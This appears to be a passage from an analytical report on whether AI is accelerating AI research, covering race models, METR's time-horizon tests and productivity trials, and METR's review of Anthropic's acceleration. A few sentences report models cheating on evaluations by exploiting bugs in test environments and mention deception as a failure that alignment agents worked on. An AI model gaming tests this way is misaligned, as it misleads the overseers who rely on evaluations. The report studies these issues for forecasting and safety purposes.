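Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion could make even a short lead unbeatable. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if the AI improved extremely quickly, because otherwise other states would keep up or interfere in time. They name automated AI research as one way AI could improve that quickly.

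In the Armstrong model, expecting an intelligence explosion raises enmity. A company that could have accepted second place may now expect to lose its business for good, and a government may expect to lose its independence. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level halves at any gap below 0.5. Enmity can rise this way without rivals becoming more hostile, because they only have to believe that the winner will keep its lead.

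*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure in more detail. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier raises a company's chance of winning it.

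In the baseline case, the three companies spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

These figures are not evidence that the real race is this dangerous. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. It is more useful to see how the result changes when a lead becomes more or less decisive:

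| How much a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival | Share of computing power spent on research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 2.5 times (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 6 times | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

A larger prize has much the same effect. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what the companies could gain. If it made up a quarter, they would use only 8% of their computing power for research. At three quarters, they would use the maximum.

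In Gan's model, companies also race harder if they expect a shorter explosion, even if a head start is worth no more. If full-speed development takes 36 months, they use 33% of their computing power for research, but if it takes 12 months, they use the maximum of 95%. Hurrying increases the danger because safety research has less time to catch up, but it also reduces the time that each company spends running dangerous systems. The total risk in the model is the same for a shorter explosion, so the risk per month is higher and finishing quickly avoids more of it.

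A company that slows down alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a rule binding every company would. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This supports the companies' complaint that restraint by one of them isn't enough, though a drop of 18 percentage points still matters.

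Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive to a government also make it self-defeating. Like Aguirre, they warn that rivals might attack a country that was about to dominate them, and they add that rivals could steal the technology. If the country avoided a war, it would still have to control a system powerful enough to defeat the armies of great powers, with very little time to learn how. Even if it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country.

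*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States must win the race. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the country could win without China starting a war to prevent it.

A government could accept all of this and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will race, despite the risk to humanity. But if a verifiable agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

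Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case if the explosion comes from software, since outsiders might mostly fail to notice it. When each side can barely see what the other is doing, a stag hunt could easily end in a race even if both wanted to hold back.

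### Could competition slow an explosion?

Competition could also delay an explosion by dividing the resources it needs. Three rivals may each run the same failed experiment without telling each other. They compete for the same few thousand researchers, and they need to keep computing power for customers who might otherwise leave. A single dominant developer could put all the chips and the best researchers into one project. This would speed up progress most if useful experiments have to be large, since none of the three rivals might have enough chips to run them alone.

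Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much splitting computing power among companies slows research. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, because each added chip helps less than the last. If the three companies merged and still spent half their computing power on research, the merged company would have three times as much for research as each had before. By Gan's formula, it would finish in about 12 and a half months instead of 18, so competition would have delayed the end of the explosion by more than five months.

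But the merged company would have no rivals to beat. It could match the 18 months by using about 17% of its computing power for research, and it would finish later if it used less. If it understood the danger and weighed it as Gan's companies do, it would use far less. If it thought the danger was imaginary, or its owners were impatient, the merger would bring superintelligence sooner. The outcome under a monopoly therefore depends heavily on one group's judgement, while a race puts pressure on careful and careless companies alike.

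Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues address the question more directly by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the companies. In their model, dividing it among more companies increases both the total speed of development and the risk of disaster. Each company has fewer resources, but together they shift enough from safety to speed that total speed still rises. This is a good reason to doubt that breaking up a dominant developer would slow AI down. However, the result depends on how easily a company can turn safety resources into speed, and the people who are best at one kind of work may not be much use at the other.

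Serving customers probably does little to slow the race. In Gan's model, cutting the share of computing power used for research from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months. Computing power in the model also grows at the same rate whatever the companies do. In reality, customers help pay for new chips, and so does the money that investors put into promising rivals. A company that moved computing power from research to customers might be able to afford much more of it a year later.

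The spread of ideas could do more to slow companies down. If every company in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, so companies would still race to some extent. The model also assumes that sharing doesn't make research more productive. Companies that shared their results would have less reason to hurry, but they would also get more done in each hour of work because they would waste less time on approaches that others had already found didn't work.

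None of these effects determines whether an explosion is possible. In Eth and Davidson's formula, a company with fewer chips takes longer to double its software efficiency the first time, but r determines whether later doublings get shorter. Splitting the industry's resources might therefore delay an explosion by months or years without preventing it. The delay would help if companies and governments used it to do safety research or agree to slow down, but a race gives them less reason to do either.

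## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

The growth models and the race models both assume that AI can do AI research. In controlled tests, researchers check part of that assumption by giving AI models research tasks and comparing their results with people's. The latest large set of tests comes from METR, the nonprofit whose data Tadepalli used. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

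The update added much longer tasks than METR had used before, and more open-ended ones that a computer can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

One of the judgement tasks was to design new tests of AI systems, which is what METR's own researchers do. They scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful. METR describes models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" at test design and Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, as "borderline above the bar", so a design can apparently meet that bar without being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

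### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 200-hour tasks, its time horizon is 40 hours, though the model may finish much faster. One task that takes human programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI, is speeding up software for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips while keeping all the software's features.

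| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from a week of human work to a month in about seven months, and to a year in about 20 months.

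A model with a week-long horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week, because it fails half of the tasks of that length and its horizon in other kinds of work may be far shorter. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of models' poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Such gaps matter less for AI research, which is mostly code and text, than for predicting when AI will match people at everything.

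A more important limitation is that the tasks are tidy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score. The models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI benchmarks in general have this bias because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He believes that forecasts based on METR's chart therefore greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

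Tests on real work partly support him. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But an assistant that falls short of that standard can still save people a lot of time, so this result is stronger evidence against full automation than against a speed-up.

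### Why measurement is getting harder

The best models quickly become too capable for the tests to measure well. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The estimate of a model's horizon then depends on the few tasks the model still fails, so one or two lucky successes can change the estimate greatly.

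Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to calibrate. To time five experts on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for five weeks of skilled work. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are therefore estimates. If the tasks that METR estimates at 40 hours would take people only 20, a 40-hour horizon is actually 20 hours. The trend could also be wrong, because METR measured the times for many of the short tasks but estimated them for most of the long ones.

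Models also cheat, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test environment instead of solving the problem. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts. Counting them as successes would exaggerate the model's skill, but counting them as failures could understate it, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating.

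### Trials with software developers

Time horizons describe what AI can do alone. To find out how much it helps people, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools, which at the time mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

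AI made the developers 19% slower, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and still believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small, so the true slowdown could have been between 2% and 40%.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, since the models it tested had time horizons of about an hour or less. But the developers' mistake is still relevant. They were experienced and were judging their own work, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. A company that asks its staff how much AI speeds them up could get an equally misleading answer.

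METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded in a February 2026 update that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since the trial might have required them to do those tasks without it. These omissions made the measured speed-up too small. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their productivity.

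*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives METR's overall estimate as a 6% speed-up, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. METR thought the true figure was probably higher than its data suggested, and that recent models did speed developers up materially. AI's effect on developer speed has therefore clearly improved since the first trial, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

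METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, gave every participant AI, so nobody had reason to refuse to take part over having to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

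The pilot is direct evidence that a newer model makes people faster at real AI engineering work. However, it covered only one task, and the result was easy to score by timing a script. It also compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which AI agents did research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic gave the agents ten known failures, including deception, and a benchmark that measured each one. The agents proposed ways to train a small model out of each failure, tried them, looked at the scores and tried again.

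The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

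A method can raise a test score without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic therefore also checked the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements persisted, which makes it unlikely that the agents had just learned to game the original scores.

The comparison with people was uneven, since eight hours allows only a few rounds of training and testing. But a company choosing between people and agents cares about the result and the price, and agents can keep working for days. In an earlier study by Anthropic, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on how to train a model without the correct answers. Their best method closed 97% of the gap with a model trained with them, and the project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

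Anthropic also tried starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers, but this did not improve the results. The agents could test so many ideas that their starting point hardly mattered. People had still made the most important choices, by deciding which ten failures were worth fixing and building or choosing the benchmarks for them. An alignment failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so agents working this way would have no score to improve.

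### Judging what is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good research ideas. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred. Random guessing would score 50%, and an experienced researcher would score an estimated 77%. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%.

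With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range, so it is only weak evidence that the model has any research judgement. The gap between its score and the researchers' 77% is too large to put down to luck.

A deeper problem is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. They seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and nobody has carried out both projects in each pair to see which is more informative. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, used an outcome instead of expert judgment. Models had to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Leading models were bad at this too, though the test's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of research quality.

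By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished papers without knowing who had written them. In the large majority of cases, they preferred the AI's review to one by a well-paid expert. Reviewing a paper and choosing a research project evidently require different kinds of judgement. A reviewer examines a finished paper for errors and gaps, whereas someone choosing a project has to guess what nobody has found out yet.

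Training methods help explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of answers an hour. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Companies can therefore produce far more training signal for carrying out research than for choosing what to research.

### From single tasks to a research programme

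Weak research judgement might not stop the feedback loop if models can make up for it by running many experiments. Anthropic's agents did not need good first ideas because each trial was cheap and came with a score. A company that can test a hundred small changes overnight can keep the ones that work. But if testing an idea takes a three-month training run, the company can make only a few attempts and needs to choose them well. How much research judgement matters therefore depends partly on whether small experiments predict large-scale results, which is still unsettled.

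Automatic scoring also affects how well AI can handle long projects. Suppose a project consists of ten consecutive week-long tasks, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one. If a computer can tell when an attempt has failed, the model can try again, and it will need about 20 attempts on average to finish the project. If nobody can tell, the chance that all ten results are right is only about one in a thousand. A model with the same time horizon can therefore fully automate the work in one field but produce impressive-looking work full of errors in another.

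Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the whole project. If work like the script in METR's pilot makes up a third of a project, doing it 1.8 times as fast shortens the project by only about 15%. The rest is waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to do next, and the project's speed is soon limited by the tasks AI can't do. But the tests can also miss gains a company would get from AI, because they give a model one well-defined assignment, while a company can run thousands of agents and take on projects that would never have been worth a person's time.

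Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research in total, and the extra research has to lead to a more capable model. Tests of single tasks provide evidence about the first stage but almost none about the second, in which a shortage of computing power for experiments could waste the extra labour, or the third, in which each improvement may be harder to find than the last. To learn about the later stages, researchers have to study a whole company, as METR tried to do in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

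The gap could also affect safety research and capabilities research differently. Baig and colleagues point out that automating safety research will require models to do well at hard-to-verify tasks, such as judging ideas. Much of capabilities research is easy to score, for example by the speed of a training script or the number of problems a model solves. Anthropic's agents made progress on safety where someone had already found a way to measure a failure, but the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody knows how to measure. If automation speeds up capabilities research first, a company in a race would have to hold back its most productive research to let safety work catch up.

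## Measurements inside the companies

Finding out whether faster work on single tasks adds up to faster progress requires comparing a company's models over time, including unreleased ones. Anthropic let METR do this in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal benchmark scores and records of training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

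Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### About twice as fast

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

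The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which put unreleased and released models on the same timeline. It then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean they now rose by 19.

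| Models and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models or method. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

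METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 but did not settle which is right. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise would not reflect real improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The benchmarks are another problem, because Anthropic's best models now solve most of the tasks in many of them.

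The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

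Revenue is a less reliable sign of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

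### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

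The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This evidence better supports the claim that AI speeds up research than the claim that AI can run it. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

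Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

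METR's independence has limits too. It depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose that access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

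Still, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose formula for research output appears in the growth models, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These low expectations make wishful thinking a less likely explanation for METR's conclusion, but they don't replace the missing data.

### Cotra's estimate of tenfold uplift

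Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have given researchers a much larger *uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies their useful output. Her estimate of the uplift, about 10, depends on several assumptions.

She first treats capabilities as effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. This assumes that when scores on the index rise twice as fast, effective compute is also growing twice as fast. If Anthropic had become better at preparing models for the benchmarks, scores could have accelerated more than effective compute did.

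She also assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, threefold from larger training runs and threefold from better algorithms. At twice the pace, it grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. Larger training runs still supply a factor of 3, so algorithms have to supply a factor of 27. That would once have taken three years, so algorithms are improving three times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

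She next assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms. With no extra computing power, algorithmic progress then increases with the square root of labour. Doubling progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much, so the required uplift is about 4 to 9. Greenblatt's formula gives labour slightly more weight, which would lower the range to about 3.5 to 7.4. If experiments mattered much more than labour, the required uplift would be higher.

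Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff and computing power keep growing at about their old rates, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. She thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months.

The result is very sensitive to the overall acceleration. The table applies her method to some of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half of all progress. It leaves out her final adjustment for harder ideas and attributes the entire acceleration to AI.

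| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

If AI causes only 80% of the acceleration in the third row, the required uplift falls from 7.8 to about 6. Someone who thinks the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold can accept Cotra's reasoning and still conclude that researchers are about three times as productive.

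Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything they do sped up equally. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people have to coordinate and can't do every job in parallel.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate of 10. But their figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR considered it very loose evidence. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may also be reporting speed instead of value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI use earlier in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The staff's figure therefore adds little support to Cotra's estimate.

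### What eight times as much code implies

Another approach is to measure how much code people produce. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging (adding approved changes to a shared project) eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

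Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure would imply about research. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI had not helped with anything else. In the simplest version of his model,

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa (2026) shows that this result depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, such as choosing experiments. Results of this kind normally depend heavily on that elasticity.

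| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding once AI makes it quick. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which also frees many hours for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up can explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

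AI probably helps most with unimportant code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagreed.

The estimate could be too high for several reasons. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by Kwa's rough middle figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. And some researchers may write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun.

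If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what would remain after trimming is worthless, useful code has increased only 2.7-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

Longer code probably can't explain most of the increase, though. Kwa notes that output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. He doubts that the newer models write much wordier code than earlier ones. His method also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as productive, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

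Kwa's central estimate is hard to reconcile with Cotra's. With Cotra's assumptions and an even split between algorithms and training compute, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, the low figure that METR said would not surprise it. Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 10 from code alone only if code output rises a hundredfold. If code output rose only eightfold, AI would have to make researchers about 12 times as productive at everything else to reach the same uplift.

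Part of the gap comes from timing. Kwa used data from the spring, while Cotra was estimating uplift in the autumn, after Anthropic had developed better models. AI may also have started to help much more with tasks other than coding. But a jump from 2.5 to 10 in a few months is large enough to suggest that at least one estimate is far off. An uplift of several times fits most of the evidence better than either extreme.

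Outside critics had already doubted Anthropic's interpretation of the code figures. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the figures showed the technology was helpful but not that it had made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's essay appeared days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave readers a reason to be suspicious.

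Their criticism of code as a measure is still valid, but they made it five months before METR published its assessment, which relies on the models' abilities rather than the amount of code staff write. A sceptic now also has to explain the faster rise in benchmark scores, perhaps by pointing to the slow earlier period or to the gap between benchmarks and real research.

### What the companies' figures count

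The companies publish several other numbers that are easy to confuse with a measure of research progress.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged code (Anthropic, June 2026) | Code that Claude wrote, as a share of all code the company added to its systems | Who decided what to build, and how useful it was |
| 26% of research and development, up from 1% five months earlier (Anthropic, August 2026) | Work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | How much faster the remaining work goes |
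| A fourfold gain in output (Anthropic, March 2026) | The median estimate that staff gave of their own productivity | Errors in judging one's own work |
| 3.1 days of agent work per human workday (OpenAI, September 2026) | The amount of work that AI agents do | How much that work advances research |

The 80% figure is compatible with almost any effect on research, since writing code is only part of the job.

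The rise from 1% to 26% is more relevant because it counts work that people have mostly handed over. Suppose AI does 26% of the work with no human effort, and people do the remaining 74% as slowly as before. If all parts of the work have to grow in proportion, the same staff could then complete about 1.35 times as much. Doubling research output would therefore require AI to speed up much of the supervised work too. The rate of change is more striking than the level, but the first tasks a company hands over are probably the easiest.

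Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the fourfold figure was very unlikely to be true in the fullest sense. That would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. An employee who finishes one programming task four times as fast could honestly report a fourfold gain without meaning that.

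OpenAI's figure has a different weakness. Agents can work overnight on experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, so their hours could be many times the human staff's while people still did most of the important work.

In May 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had sped up a calculation used in training its Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. This is a small, directly measured example of AI making its successors cheaper to train, but it covers only one improvement and doesn't show how much AI speeds up Google's research as a whole.

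### How close Anthropic is to its threshold

During 2026, Anthropic came steadily closer to saying that AI had doubled its pace of progress, the threshold in its safety policy. METR sometimes thought Anthropic's statements should have gone further.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It said the staff survey was too small, asked imprecise questions and showed little about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion partly because later tests had shown that the model could not do research in important fields. Outsiders had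 trouble judging the report because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

In April, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. By August, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

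A private version of the August report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used data in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold.

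In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes high.

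Anthropic's statement in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold is harder to interpret. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong, so saying "may" commits it to little. But seven months earlier, Anthropic had described the same threshold as well out of reach. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, its current progress could be twice METR's baseline and still less than twice the fastest earlier rate. Deciding whether the company has met its threshold therefore requires knowing which earlier period counts.

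### Why experts read the same numbers differently

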